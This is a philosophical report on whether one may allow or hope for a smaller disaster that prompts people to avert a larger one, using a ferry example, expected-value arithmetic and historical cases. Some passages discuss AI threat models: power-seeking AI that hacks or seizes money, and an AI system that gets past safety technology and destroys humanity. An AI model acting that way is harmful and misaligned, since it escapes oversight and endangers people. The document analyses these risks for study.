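# The ethics of allowing or hoping for a smaller disaster that would help avert a larger one

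## What an instructive disaster is

An instructive disaster is a harmful event that would lead people to prevent a larger disaster. The idea tends to come up where warnings have failed. In arguments over nuclear power, the climate and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI), some people say that only a catastrophe can make governments act. That claim is a forecast, but it also raises a moral problem. If a limited loss of life now would prevent a far greater one later, a person who could stop the smaller disaster seems to have a reason to let it happen. The ethical questions are whether that reason could ever be good enough, and whether anyone may hope for such a disaster or be glad of it afterwards.

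A smaller disaster is instructive if it leads people to draw the right lesson and act on it, and their action prevents a larger disaster that would otherwise probably have happened. This report calls drawing the lesson and acting on it "uptake". If the larger disaster was never likely, or if people were about to prevent it anyway, the smaller one has averted nothing, however much everyone learned. "Backlash" is a response to the smaller disaster that makes the larger one more likely, for instance when a frightened public demands a remedy more dangerous than the original fault.

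A disaster is instructive only if it helps avert a larger one through what people learn from it. A small forest fire that burns off dead wood may prevent a big one by removing fuel, but it isn't instructive, because it would have the same effect if nobody heard of it. A small fire that leads a town to clear its dead wood is instructive. The distinction matters because a lesson works only through the decisions of other people, who may not respond as hoped. They might also have learned the same thing from something less harmful, such as a near miss, which is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not.

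Suppose a small ferry with 20 people aboard is about to leave port with a fault that will sink it. A safety inspector knows this and can stop the ferry. A fleet of large ferries has the same fault, and the authorities have ignored her written warnings about it. If the small ferry sinks, they may ground the fleet. The sinking is the smaller disaster, the grounding is the uptake, and the loss of a large ferry full of passengers is the larger disaster. But an inquiry might blame the captain and leave the fleet alone. Backlash is also possible, since the operator might withdraw its small ferries and move everyone onto the large ones in the belief that they are safer. Whether the sinking would save lives on balance depends on how likely each response is.

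### Six things a person might do or feel

People who talk of "letting" a disaster happen, or of "needing" one, can mean at least six things. The inspector could cause the disaster, for example by opening a valve below the waterline. She could remove a protection against it, by switching off a pump that is keeping the ferry afloat. She could fail to prevent it, by leaving the detention order unsigned. She could hope for it. She could be glad of it afterwards. And she could make use of it once it has happened, by taking photographs of the wreck to the minister and demanding that he ground the fleet.

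Judging one of these does not settle how to judge the others. Causing the sinking, switching off the pump and leaving the order unsigned all affect whether 20 people live, but taking the photographs to the minister does not, because the passengers are already dead by then. Someone can consistently think that sinking the ferry is monstrous and that the inspector has a duty to cite the wreck.

Hope by itself changes nothing outside the person who hopes. If it is wrong, it must be for some other reason, perhaps the attitude it expresses towards the passengers, or the risk that an inspector who hopes for a sinking will check the next hull less carefully. People's hopes also don't always match their conduct. An inspector may work all night to keep the ferry in port and catch herself wishing that she would fail, while another may leave the order unsigned out of laziness and sincerely hope that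 the ferry gets across.

Gladness also differs because it comes after the event, when more is known. Before the sinking, nobody knows whether the authorities will learn anything from it. A year later, the fleet is in dry dock, and the number of lives saved is easier to estimate. A person may then be glad, on balance, of something it would have been wrong to bring about, or be glad that the fleet was taken out of service and still grieve over the sinking that led to it.

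The person's role also matters. Stopping unsafe ships is the inspector's job. A passer-by who notices the fault has a weaker duty, and an engineer abroad who reads about it may only be able to hope that the disaster happens or that it doesn't. Removing a protection is harder to classify than failing to stop a ship. If the inspector switches off a pump, it is not obvious whether she has done something to the passengers or merely stopped helping them. The answer may depend on whose pump it was and whether the passengers were relying on it.

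Predicting a disaster and believing that only a disaster will work both differ from all six. A person can do either and still do everything possible to prevent a disaster.

### Some terms from moral philosophy

The expected value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the outcomes have values v₁, v₂, … and probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the expected value is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … Counting only lives, a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 people has an expected value of five lives, the same as saving five people for certain.

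Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. When the consequences are uncertain, they commonly go by expected value. For a consequentialist, it makes no difference in itself whether the inspector sinks the ferry or merely lets it sail, provided that the same people live and die. It may well make a difference indirectly, because an inspector who is caught sabotaging ships ruins public trust in inspection. Whether consequentialism permits an instructive disaster therefore depends entirely on the facts of the case.

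Other philosophers believe in constraints, which are moral rules against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce more good. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and sharing out his organs. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, even though four more people would survive. Some philosophers regard such rules as absolute. Others think each constraint no longer applies once the harm at stake passes some threshold, so that killing one person to save five is forbidden but killing one to save a million might not be. Thresholds are hard to avoid in this subject because the larger disasters are often enormous.

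Doing harm means causing it, such as by holding a swimmer under water, while allowing harm means failing to prevent it, such as by not throwing her a rope. Those who give this distinction moral weight claim that, other things being equal, doing harm takes more to justify than allowing it. They do not usually think that allowing harm is fine, and leaving the swimmer to drown when a rope is at hand is a terrible thing to do.

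A harm is a means if the plan needs it, and a side effect if the planner foresees it but the plan would work without it. Suppose the inspector has time to reach only one pier, and goes to stop a large ferry, knowing that the small one will sink. The 20 deaths are a side effect, because her plan doesn't need them and she would be glad if the small ferry stayed afloat. Now suppose she has time to reach both piers, but leaves the small ferry alone because deaths on it will make the authorities ground the fleet. Those deaths are a means, because her plan would fail if everyone on the small ferry survived. In both cases she allows the deaths and does not cause them. But someone who thinks allowing harm is easier to justify than doing harm can still object strongly to the second case, because her plan needs the deaths.

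### The idea that disasters teach

The idea that disasters teach lessons is an old religious one. *Penser dans la perspective du pire* (Guillin, 2020), a philosophical survey of thinking about catastrophe, describes how in classical theodicy (the attempt to reconcile a good and all-powerful God with the evil in the world) a catastrophe was both a punishment for a fault and a warning to repent. Rousseau drew a different kind of lesson from the Lisbon earthquake of 1755. He wrote to Voltaire that nature had not built twenty thousand houses of six or seven storeys there, and that the damage would have been far smaller if the inhabitants had lived further apart and in lighter buildings. An instructive disaster must teach something people can act on before the next one, as a city could with Rousseau's lesson. According to Guillin, people still looked for a culprit after this change, but they blamed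 the negligent instead of sinners.

In *Fortune* in June 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann considered whether industrial societies might ban technology. He concluded that they could do so only if the disasters they feared had already happened and had completely disillusioned them. He added that even the recent wars had not disillusioned them to that extent, since industrial life had recovered particularly well in the worst-hit areas. On his view, then, a disaster might be necessary for restraint but not sufficient. Grandazzi (2006) quotes the passage in *Commemorating the Chernobyl disaster*, an essay on what people learned from the 1986 reactor accident.

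The phrase "pedagogical catastrophes" comes from the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont's 1977 book *L'Avenir est notre affaire* (The Future Is Our Business). He wrote that he sensed a series of catastrophes coming, which people were diligently if unconsciously organising. He would call them pedagogical if they were large enough to wake the world but not large enough to crush everything. He thought only such catastrophes could overcome human inertia and commentators' habit of dismissing as "apocalypse psychosis" any warning about a danger that was well established but profitable. His idea is close to the ferry case, where warnings were also ignored. It sets an upper limit on the size of the disaster, which later versions tend to omit.

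De Rougemont had nuclear power chiefly in mind. *Régions, écologie*, a chapter on his political thought, recounts that the book came out around the time of the July 1977 demonstration at Creys-Malville against a planned breeder reactor between Lyon and Geneva. A protester, Vital Michalon, died there after clashes with the security forces. De Rougemont had supported nuclear energy in the 1950s, but by 1977 he worried about accidents, waste, cost and the programme's secrecy. After the demonstration, he and Prince Sadruddin Aga Khan founded a group in Geneva that called for independent expertise and open debate. He seems to have wanted people to change course before a catastrophe taught them to. A 1985 interview with him is titled "Please God that I am a false prophet". He thought catastrophes would teach people, but there is little sign that he hoped for them, and none that he thought anyone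 should let them happen.

At about the same time, the philosopher Hans Jonas was working out a version in which the disaster does not have to occur. As Guillin explains it, Jonas's "heuristics of fear" relies on a vivid and well-argued picture of a coming catastrophe to move people whom abstract reasoning does not move. One prophesies doom in order to prevent it. De Rougemont, if his remark about inertia is taken at face value, despaired of this working on its own, and the two men disagree largely about what people will respond to.

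Chernobyl looked like a test of whether people learn from catastrophe, but in *Eurotaoismus* (1989) the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk expected believers in such learning to explain away a disappointing result. In the passage that Grandazzi quotes, he predicted that they would declare that "even Chernobyl wasn't bad enough", because those who wished to carry on as before would close ranks. It would follow that worse things had to happen, "but up to what point?" One chapter's title asks how much catastrophe human beings need. Sloterdijk suspected that people who had refused advice while they could still take it would also refuse to learn from experience. In *Deep Time Ecstasy*, a review of the English translation, Andersson (2022) finds a similar but wider doubt in the book, where Sloterdijk pictures modern humanity as a student without a teacher, who has yet to find out whether it can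 teach itself anything about its situation on the planet.

His question exposes a weakness in the theory. If every failure to learn counts as proof that the disaster was too small, no outcome could show that the theory was wrong. Someone who let the small ferry sink, and then saw the rest of the fleet keep sailing as before, would have the same reason to let a somewhat larger ferry sink next. De Rougemont's upper limit rules this out in principle. But there may be no disaster that is both large enough to convince people and small enough to be worth it, because the smallest one that would persuade them might be about as bad as the one it was supposed to avert. People discussing AI have since used Chernobyl as a yardstick, and one executive called a disaster on that scale the best case.

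Grandazzi goes further than Sloterdijk's question and concludes that the teaching effect is bound to fail, because the idea assumes that graver catastrophes necessarily teach people more. That conclusion seems too strong, even on the evidence in the same essay. Grandazzi credits Chernobyl with a crisis of trust in both liberal and socialist countries and with more caution about new technology. People apparently learned something, though much less than Grandazzi thinks they should have.

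The phrase has lived on in French environmental politics. Serge Latouche, an economist by training and a leading theorist of degrowth (a deliberate move away from ever-rising production and consumption), endorsed it in a December 2018 interview with *Le Monde* (Cazenave and Charrel, 2018, *Serge Latouche : « La décroissance vise le travailler moins pour travailler mieux »*). He compared consumer society to a drug addict who knows he is heading for a wall but prefers not to believe it. He had given up on a gentle transition and said that only a shock could now bring people to their senses. He believed strongly in "la pédagogie des catastrophes" because society could change course very quickly under such conditions.

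His example was May 1968, when revolt broke out in a France that *Le Monde* had recently described as bored. This supports the claim about speed but offers little support for the claim about catastrophes, since May 1968 was an uprising, not a disaster from which anyone learned. Latouche also expected the next big economic crisis to bring some retreat from globalisation, which would make local experiments in degrowth easier. The crisis would help by changing the circumstances, much as the forest fire helps by burning the dead wood, and would not need to teach anyone anything. Unlike de Rougemont, he set no upper limit. He also thought that the catastrophe he had once hoped to avoid was already under way, which makes it hard to separate the smaller disaster from the larger one.

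Some writers have described catastrophe as a kind of rescue as well as a lesson. In a 2011 book on the "good use" of catastrophes, the French essayist Régis Debray called catastrophe a means of moral rearmament and a last warning before redemption. *Recension d'ouvrage : « Régis Debray, Du bon usage des catastrophes »*, a review of the book, quotes these words with some enthusiasm. The philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote for decades about the nuclear threat, could not stand this sort of talk. Guillin cites his complaint that German editorials in favour of nuclear arms kept quoting Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, what saves us grows as well. Anders asked whether anyone could imagine the Americans comforting the people of Hiroshima with that line on the eve of the attack. He was attacking people who found something positive in horror itself, which de Rougemont did not, but his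 complaint also applies to the ferry, because the 20 passengers will not be among those who benefit from the lesson.

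## The argument that allowing the smaller disaster saves lives

About a month before the attack on Hiroshima, the physicist Edward Teller argued that using the atomic bomb in combat might help prevent future wars, a reason unrelated to defeating Japan. *Martian perspectives* (2012), a post on the history of nuclear weapons, recounts that his colleague Leo Szilard wanted him to agree that the United States should not use the bomb without warning. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller answered that there was no chance of outlawing any one weapon, and that if people had a slim chance of survival, it lay in getting rid of wars. He thought the public had to learn the facts about the bomb, which might convince everybody that the next war would be fatal. For that purpose, he wrote, "actual combat use might even be the best thing". The deaths from the bomb would be the smaller disaster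 and the next war the larger one. Teller himself was only deciding whether to object to the bomb's use.

Teller's letter leaves several steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument for allowing a smaller disaster has five premises:

1. The larger disaster is likely.
2. The smaller disaster would make it less likely.
3. The expected number of lives saved in this way exceeds the number lost in the smaller disaster.
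4. Nothing less harmful would do as well.
5. A person may do whatever minimises expected harm.

If all five are true, a person who could prevent the smaller disaster may let it happen.

Premise 1, on how likely the larger disaster is, is a question for people who know the hazard, such as marine engineers in the ferry case. Premise 2, that a smaller disaster would reduce the danger, depends on whether people learn from disasters, and the evidence on that is historical. Premise 3, which compares the lives saved and lost, is arithmetic once someone has supplied the figures, though the comparison gives strange results when the larger disaster is human extinction. Premise 4 fails if something harmless could teach the same lesson. Premise 5 is the only purely moral one. People who reject it may think that causing a disaster differs from failing to prevent one, that nobody may use the victims to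 teach others a lesson, or that nobody has the authority to make this choice without the victims' consent.

Consequentialists make a stronger claim than premise 5. According to *Consequentialism*, a set of university lecture notes, they hold that a person ought to do the act with the best outcome, not merely that she may. On this view, if the first four premises are true and the inspector goes by expected outcomes, she must leave the detention order unsigned, and saving the 20 passengers would be wrong. Someone might accept that she may leave the order unsigned without accepting that she must.

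### When allowing gives fewer expected deaths

Let S be the number of deaths in the smaller disaster and B the number in the larger one. Let q₀ be the chance of the larger disaster if someone prevents the smaller one, and q₁ the chance of it if the smaller one happens. Suppose for now that the smaller disaster is certain unless someone steps in. Preventing it then leads to q₀B expected deaths, and allowing it leads to S + q₁B. Allowing gives fewer expected deaths only if

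(q₀ − q₁) × B > S

For the argument to hold, the reduction in the chance of the larger disaster, multiplied by the deaths that disaster would cause, must exceed the deaths in the smaller one.

In practice, the smaller disaster might not happen even if nobody intervenes. Let p be the chance that it does, and suppose that if luck prevents it, the risk of the larger disaster stays at q₀. The expected deaths from standing back are now p(S + q₁B) + (1 − p)q₀B. Subtracting this from q₀B, the expected deaths from intervening, leaves

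p × [(q₀ − q₁)B − S]

A smaller p shrinks the expected saving or loss of lives from standing back, but as long as p is above zero, it can't turn a loss into a saving. The inspector therefore can't justify leaving the order unsigned by pointing out that the ferry would probably have got across. This assumes that prevention endangers no one. If stopping ferries put patrol crews in danger, they would run that risk whether or not the ferry was going to sink, and p could then affect whether standing back saves lives overall.

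Suppose that in the ferry case S = 20, B = 1,000 and q₀ = 10%. If the inspector stops the small ferry, the expected number of deaths is 100. Letting it sink leads to fewer expected deaths only if the risk to the large ferries falls by more than two percentage points, to below 8%. So a one-in-ten chance of the larger disaster can be "likely" enough for the argument, because so many people would die in it.

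Now suppose that uptake has chance u and removes a fraction e of the risk. Then q₁ = q₀(1 − ue), and the condition becomes

u × e > S / (q₀B) = 20 / 100 = 0.2

If the authorities have an even chance of grounding the fleet (u = 0.5), and grounding it removes four-fifths of the risk (e = 0.8), then u × e is 0.4, which meets the condition. The risk falls from 10% to 6%. Expected deaths are 60 from the larger disaster and 20 from the smaller, or 80 in all, a net saving of 20.

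That saving is an average, not the likely outcome. The sinking saves lives only if a large ferry would otherwise sink (a 10% chance), the authorities respond (50%) and the remedy works (80%). The chance of all three is 4%. In the other 96% of cases, 20 people die and their deaths avert nothing. A consequentialist who goes by expected value accepts losing 20 lives for a 4% chance of saving 1,000.

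### Backlash and other costs

The sum so far leaves out backlash. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the operator moves everyone onto the large ferries, which raises the risk of the larger disaster by five percentage points. That adds 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 expected deaths. The lesson must now make up for 30 deaths instead of 20, so u × e must exceed 0.3. With the same figures for uptake as before, the sum looks like this:

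| Response to the sinking | Chance | Risk of the larger disaster afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 50% | 2% | 10 |
| Backlash | 20% | 15% | 30 |
| No change | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| All responses | 100% | 7% | 70 |

Adding the 20 passengers gives 90 expected deaths, compared with 100 if the inspector stops the ferry. The argument still holds, but the expected saving is half what it was without the backlash. The argument also now requires the original risk to be above 7.5%, rather than 5%.

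In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls something an existential risk factor if it increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent ruin. *Existential risk factor*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, gives his definition along with its converse, an existential security factor, which lowers that probability. People who hope that a disaster will be instructive are counting on it to be a security factor. But the same disaster may be a risk factor, in which case q₁ is higher than q₀, and allowing it adds to the expected deaths from the larger disaster as well as causing deaths of its own.

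A disaster can become a risk factor even if no one draws the wrong lesson from it, because it can use up the money and attention needed to deal with the larger danger. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an analysis of events that might prompt governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, gives the example of a severe pandemic that someone creates with the help of AI. The pandemic might overwhelm governments while barely slowing AI research, so that the time to act on the lesson runs out. It might also cause backlash by becoming an excuse to develop AI faster, for use against the next pandemic. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, raise a similar worry about their own proposal to let AI put many people out of work quickly so that angry workers will demand a ban on advanced AI. They concede that mass unemployment might leave more skilled people willing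 to misuse the technology, bring authoritarians to power who would not cooperate on a ban, and increase the risk of nuclear war.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe a "Crucial Scenario" in which a safety technology stops a powerful AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more capable, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They infer that much work on preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because it lowers the chance of a ban on research that would make AI more capable. They write that the size of this downside depends on how likely accidents are to lead to bans and how much bans matter for survival. It also depends on the benefits of preventing the accident and of delaying a ban, since people continue to enjoy the rewards of AI until a ban takes effect.

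Most of these have a counterpart in the ferry calculation, but the benefits of delay do not. If grounding a fleet leads some passengers to take a dangerous coast road and they are killed, their deaths also count against the plan, along with the original 20. Cappelen and his co-authors do not conclude that people should let any given accident happen, because preventing it would certainly spare the victims and may hardly change the chance of a ban. Their scenario makes the case look clearer than it would be in life, because they stipulate that humanity dies if the city is saved. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) give a different argument, about a doomed climber, in which safety measures make the eventual disaster bigger and not just more likely.

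### How far anyone could know the numbers

The inspector can make a reasonable estimate of q₀ by surveying the hulls and looking up how often ships with this fault have sunk. For a danger without precedent, informed people may not agree even roughly. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to discuss the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. With the other figures fixed, the largest S that passes the test is proportional to q₀, so someone who used the worried group's final estimate could accept a smaller disaster with more than 160 times as many deaths as someone who used the sceptics'.

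Splitting the question into parts does not necessarily help. Cappelen and colleagues identify four ways in which humanity might survive AI, and estimate the risk by multiplying the chances that each fails. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance of success if the earlier ones have failed gets a risk of 1 in 10,000, while a pessimist who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on their paper, Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty. In the usual sense of these terms, people face risk when they know the probabilities, as with dice, and uncertainty when they don't. The inequality treats every case as one of risk.

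Even a good forecast of the larger disaster may not be an estimate of q₀, which is the chance of that disaster if someone prevents this particular smaller one. People might still learn in some other way. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates during the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, three attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4. That attention didn't require a disaster. Published forecasts may also include the effect of disasters that have yet to happen. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later survey by the group behind the eight-week study, some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of the world's population. Anyone who used such a forecast as q₀ and then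 subtracted the effect of uptake would count the same lesson twice.

The other chance, q₁, is easy to confuse with the estimate a forecaster would give after seeing the smaller event. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024) asked forecasters how their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 would change if various things happened first. One was a warning shot in which developers have to disable or destroy an expensive AI system because it has been seeking power, for instance by hacking or taking control of money. On average, eight people with strong forecasting records said this would multiply their estimates by 2.4, and five AI experts said 1.4. With so few people, the exact figures mean little. But if the figures measured the effect of a warning shot, they would count against premise 2, because the smaller event would be raising the risk of the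 larger one.

They probably don't measure that. In a comment on *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary of the study, Will Aldred pointed out that two effects are mixed together. A warning shot is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, and it may also prompt them to reduce the danger. Only what the disaster would change matters to someone deciding whether to allow it. The inspector already knows about the fault, so she would learn nothing new from the sinking about how dangerous the large ferries are. A stranger who read about the sinking would be right to worry more about the fleet, even if the sinking had made it safer.

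Uptake is even harder to predict, because several things have to go right. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists conditions for a successful warning shot. Among other things, it must come early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, and surprise people. They must also attribute it to AI and turn against further development, and it helps if a workable policy is ready. In the ferry case, suppose there are five such steps, each with an 80% chance of going well if the earlier ones have. The chance that all five go well is only about 33%. With e still at 0.8, u × e is about 0.26, which is enough only if there is no backlash. An inspector who found each step likely could easily make the mistake of thinking that uptake was likely too.

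Estimates of how much action a smaller disaster would prompt also vary with the precedent people have in mind. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares expects little from governments because COVID-19 did not lead them to ban risky research on viruses. A commenter who disagrees cites the strong responses to the September 11 attacks and the Y2K computer bug.

### Why the person deciding is likely to be too hopeful

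A person who is considering letting a disaster happen for the sake of its lesson is badly placed to judge whether anyone will learn it. The inspector has warned about this fault for years, so she would see the wreck as conclusive proof. She may forget that a minister who knows nothing about hulls could blame a careless captain instead. She may also want to be proved right. And leaving the order unsigned spares her another quarrel with the operator, so a high estimate of u would give her an excuse for making the easier choice.

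Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that something other than argument may have kept their two groups in disagreement, and they point to research on motivated cognition, the tendency to reason towards the conclusion one wants. Their participants were only making forecasts, while an inspector with a ferry about to leave has much more at stake in her answer. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post about AI, suggests deciding in advance how to respond to an alarming event, partly to counteract motivated reasoning. The inspector could similarly write down, before she knows of any faulty ferry, how often past sinkings have led anyone to ground a fleet.

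Honest people can also make the wrong choice. Suppose ten inspectors in different ports face the same decision, and the true value of u × e is 0.2 in each, below the threshold of 0.3. Each inspector's estimate is equally likely to be 0.15 too high or 0.15 too low. The estimates are unbiased as a group, but about half of the inspectors will arrive at 0.35 and wrongly let a ferry sink. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the lot is worth.

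The inspector's decision can also lower u. Sterri and Skjelbred observe that it is hard to use an AI accident convincingly to argue for safety if you have done nothing to prevent it. If an inquiry finds that the inspector knew about the fault and left the order unsigned, it can blame her, and the operator has a strong reason to say that the ships were not the problem. She would have to keep her decision secret for u to stay at 0.5. If u fell to 0.35, u × e would be 0.28 and, once backlash is counted, the plan would lose more lives than it saved.

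A consequentialist can accept all of this. If people in the inspector's position tend to double the true value of u × e, she should act only on an estimate above 0.6, and hers is 0.4. If nobody can reliably correct for the bias, the authorities should require inspectors to stop every faulty ship, because that will save more lives than trusting their judgement case by case. Doubt about the numbers doesn't always favour prevention. An inspector who dreads having 20 deaths on her conscience may underestimate u, and more people may then die on the large ferries. On this view, errors of estimation are a reason to estimate more carefully, or to follow a rule that makes estimates unnecessary, but not to reject the principle that one should minimise expected harm.

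That reply seems right, and an inspector who took it seriously would almost always stop the ferry. But on this view, if the aim is to save lives, her only reason to stop it is that she has poor information. If she somehow knew that the sinking would lead the authorities to ground the fleet, and that a large ferry would otherwise sink, a consequentialist would tell her to let the 20 drown unless something less harmful would work. Anyone who thinks she should still stop the ferry needs an objection to premise 5.

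## Whether people learn from disasters

Someone who accepts premise 5 still needs premise 2, that the smaller disaster would make the larger one less likely. Premise 2 is a claim about how governments and voters behave, and political scientists have studied it since the 1980s. Their work and the historical record suggest what raises and lowers u, the chance of uptake, though nobody has measured it.

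### How a disaster moves an issue up the agenda

The political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that calls attention to a problem. In his account, policy tends to change when people have noticed a problem, a proposal has been worked out, and the political mood favours acting, all at the same time. A disaster gets a problem noticed and may affect the political mood, but it rarely supplies a proposal.

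Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) made the idea precise enough to test. It defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that harms a particular place or group, or reveals that such harm is possible, and that policymakers and the public learn of at almost the same moment. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention a given disaster will attract.

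Many disasters attract attention and change nothing. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, describes several ways this happens. Interest in a problem tends to fall once people see what the solutions would cost, a pattern that the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. Opposing groups may also fill the debate with rival accounts of what went wrong, as they do after school shootings in the United States. A single event seldom leads to reform by itself, and more often experience builds up over several. Even a new law is weak evidence that anyone has learned, since many such laws just give more money to existing programmes.

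Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His model related the attention a disaster received to press coverage, deaths and damage, the size of the area affected, the number of groups that spoke up, and their attitude to existing policy. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on his book, the model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes because there was more politics around earthquakes. Birkland also examined congressional testimony. Witnesses discussing hurricanes talked mainly about disaster relief, whether or not the subject was a particular storm. Witnesses discussing earthquakes talked mainly about relief when the subject was a particular earthquake, and otherwise about the National Earthquake Hazards Reduction Program, a federal scheme for research and safer building.

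Seismologists and engineers had a prevention programme to defend and extend, and there was no closely comparable group for hurricanes. Yet even in the earthquake field, an actual earthquake shifted discussion towards the needs of the victims. This is some evidence against the expectation that a disaster will teach prevention.

Oil spills show that a disaster can sometimes lead to the preventive reforms its advocates hope for. DeLeo and his co-authors credit the 1989 wreck of the tanker Exxon Valdez in Alaska with breaking a long deadlock in Congress, which then passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act changed the rules on both preventing and cleaning up spills.

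### Rules that followed deaths

The popular evidence that people learn from disasters is a list of safety laws that followed deadly ones. The Titanic is on most such lists. When it sank in April 1912, killing about 1,500 people, it had lifeboat places for roughly half of those on board. This was legal because British rules set the minimum number of boats by tonnage, and the minimum stopped rising at 10,000 tons, less than a quarter of the Titanic's size. In January 1914, 13 countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which called for a lifeboat place for everyone, better radio watches and an ice patrol in the North Atlantic.

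Much of this was already in preparation before the Titanic sank. British officials had begun to review the lifeboat scale in 1911, the ship's davits could have handled more boats than it carried, and a US law of 1910 already required radios on many passenger ships. The sinking added urgency and the principle that everyone aboard should have a place in a lifeboat, which the 1911 review had not recommended. The First World War kept the convention from taking effect on schedule. Most of the extra boats came from national rules and from shipping lines acting on their own.

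Those boats may have contributed to another disaster. In July 1915 the owners of the Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer with a history of listing, added lifeboats and rafts ahead of a new US law. Later that month the ship rolled over beside its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The transport historian George Hilton, in *Eastland: Legacy of the Titanic* (1995), argued that the added weight made an unstable ship capsize. The law was sound for most ships, but nobody had considered how it would affect one that was already top-heavy.

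The US drug law of 1938 is a better test of how much deaths can contribute to reform, because its history before the disaster is well documented. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the 1906 law was widely thought obsolete by the 1930s, but people disagreed bitterly about what should replace it. The Senate was holding hearings on a new bill by December 1933. By 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress still had not acted.

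That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, because the law did not require it. The medical history *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) puts the deaths at 105. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the stock only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, and selling it as a "solution" would have broken no law.

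Congress passed the new Act the following year. In Ballentine's account, the deaths hastened it and led legislators to add a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Ballentine credits that section with sparing the United States a thalidomide disaster 25 years later, when the sedative caused severe birth defects in Germany, England and elsewhere. If so, this may be the clearest case on record of people learning from a disaster, since a few deaths led to a rule that prevented many more injuries and deaths. Ballentine was writing in the FDA's own magazine, and the agency had an interest in telling the story this way. But the Act did add the section, and it seems unlikely that Congress would have written it in 1938 without the poisonings.

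Earlier deaths had not had this effect. FDA commissioner Walter Campbell reminded the public in 1937 that the slimming drug dinitrophenol had been killing and blinding people for years. Those cases were scattered, whereas the elixir killed people in 15 states within about two months. Chemists soon traced the deaths to one ingredient in one company's bottles. Campbell was also pressing for a stronger law already and could say at once what it should contain.

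The Hindenburg is harder to interpret. The German airship caught fire while landing in New Jersey in May 1937, and 36 people died. The fire effectively ended passenger travel by airship, though earlier crashes had killed more people, 48 on the British R101 in 1930 and 73 on the US Navy's Akron in 1933. One difference is that cameras filmed the Hindenburg burning, and a radio reporter recorded his horrified description. Another is that aeroplanes were about to replace airships anyway, and Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. Filling airships with helium instead of hydrogen would have addressed the fire risk, but the United States controlled nearly all the helium and refused to supply Germany after it annexed Austria in 1938. The accident is remembered for killing the technology, but it probably brought the end forward by only a few years.

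### Weak uptake and wrong lessons

The common belief that the Three Mile Island accident stopped the building of reactors in the United States is at best half true. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted down, with no detectable effect on public health. Utilities had already cancelled about 40 planned reactors since 1973, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and construction and borrowing cost more. They never finished any of the reactors they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the accident, utilities completed more than 50 further reactors, and the nuclear share of US electricity rose from about 11% in 1979 to about 19% in 1990.

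The accident did make things worse for the industry, since new safety requirements added to costs and delays. Federal regulators did not license another new reactor project until 2012, when they approved two units at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The units began operating commercially in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original estimate, which suggests that cost can hold back reactor building even without a recent accident.

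People also learned some straightforward lessons from the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Within nine months of Three Mile Island, US utilities had set up a body to inspect one another's plants, and regulators later demanded better training for operators and clearer control rooms. After Chernobyl in 1986, Soviet engineers modified the other reactors of the same design, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents. These changes made a repeat less likely.

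Closing reactors in response to an accident can itself cause deaths. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987. Germany shut eight reactors within months of the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, and Japan for a time shut all of its own. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) uses hourly data on power plants to estimate that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost German power, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. In Japan, imported fossil fuel raised the price of electricity, so people heated their homes less. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that at least 1,280 more people died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014 as a result. Radiation from the Fukushima accident has killed very few people, if any, though the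 evacuation killed many more.

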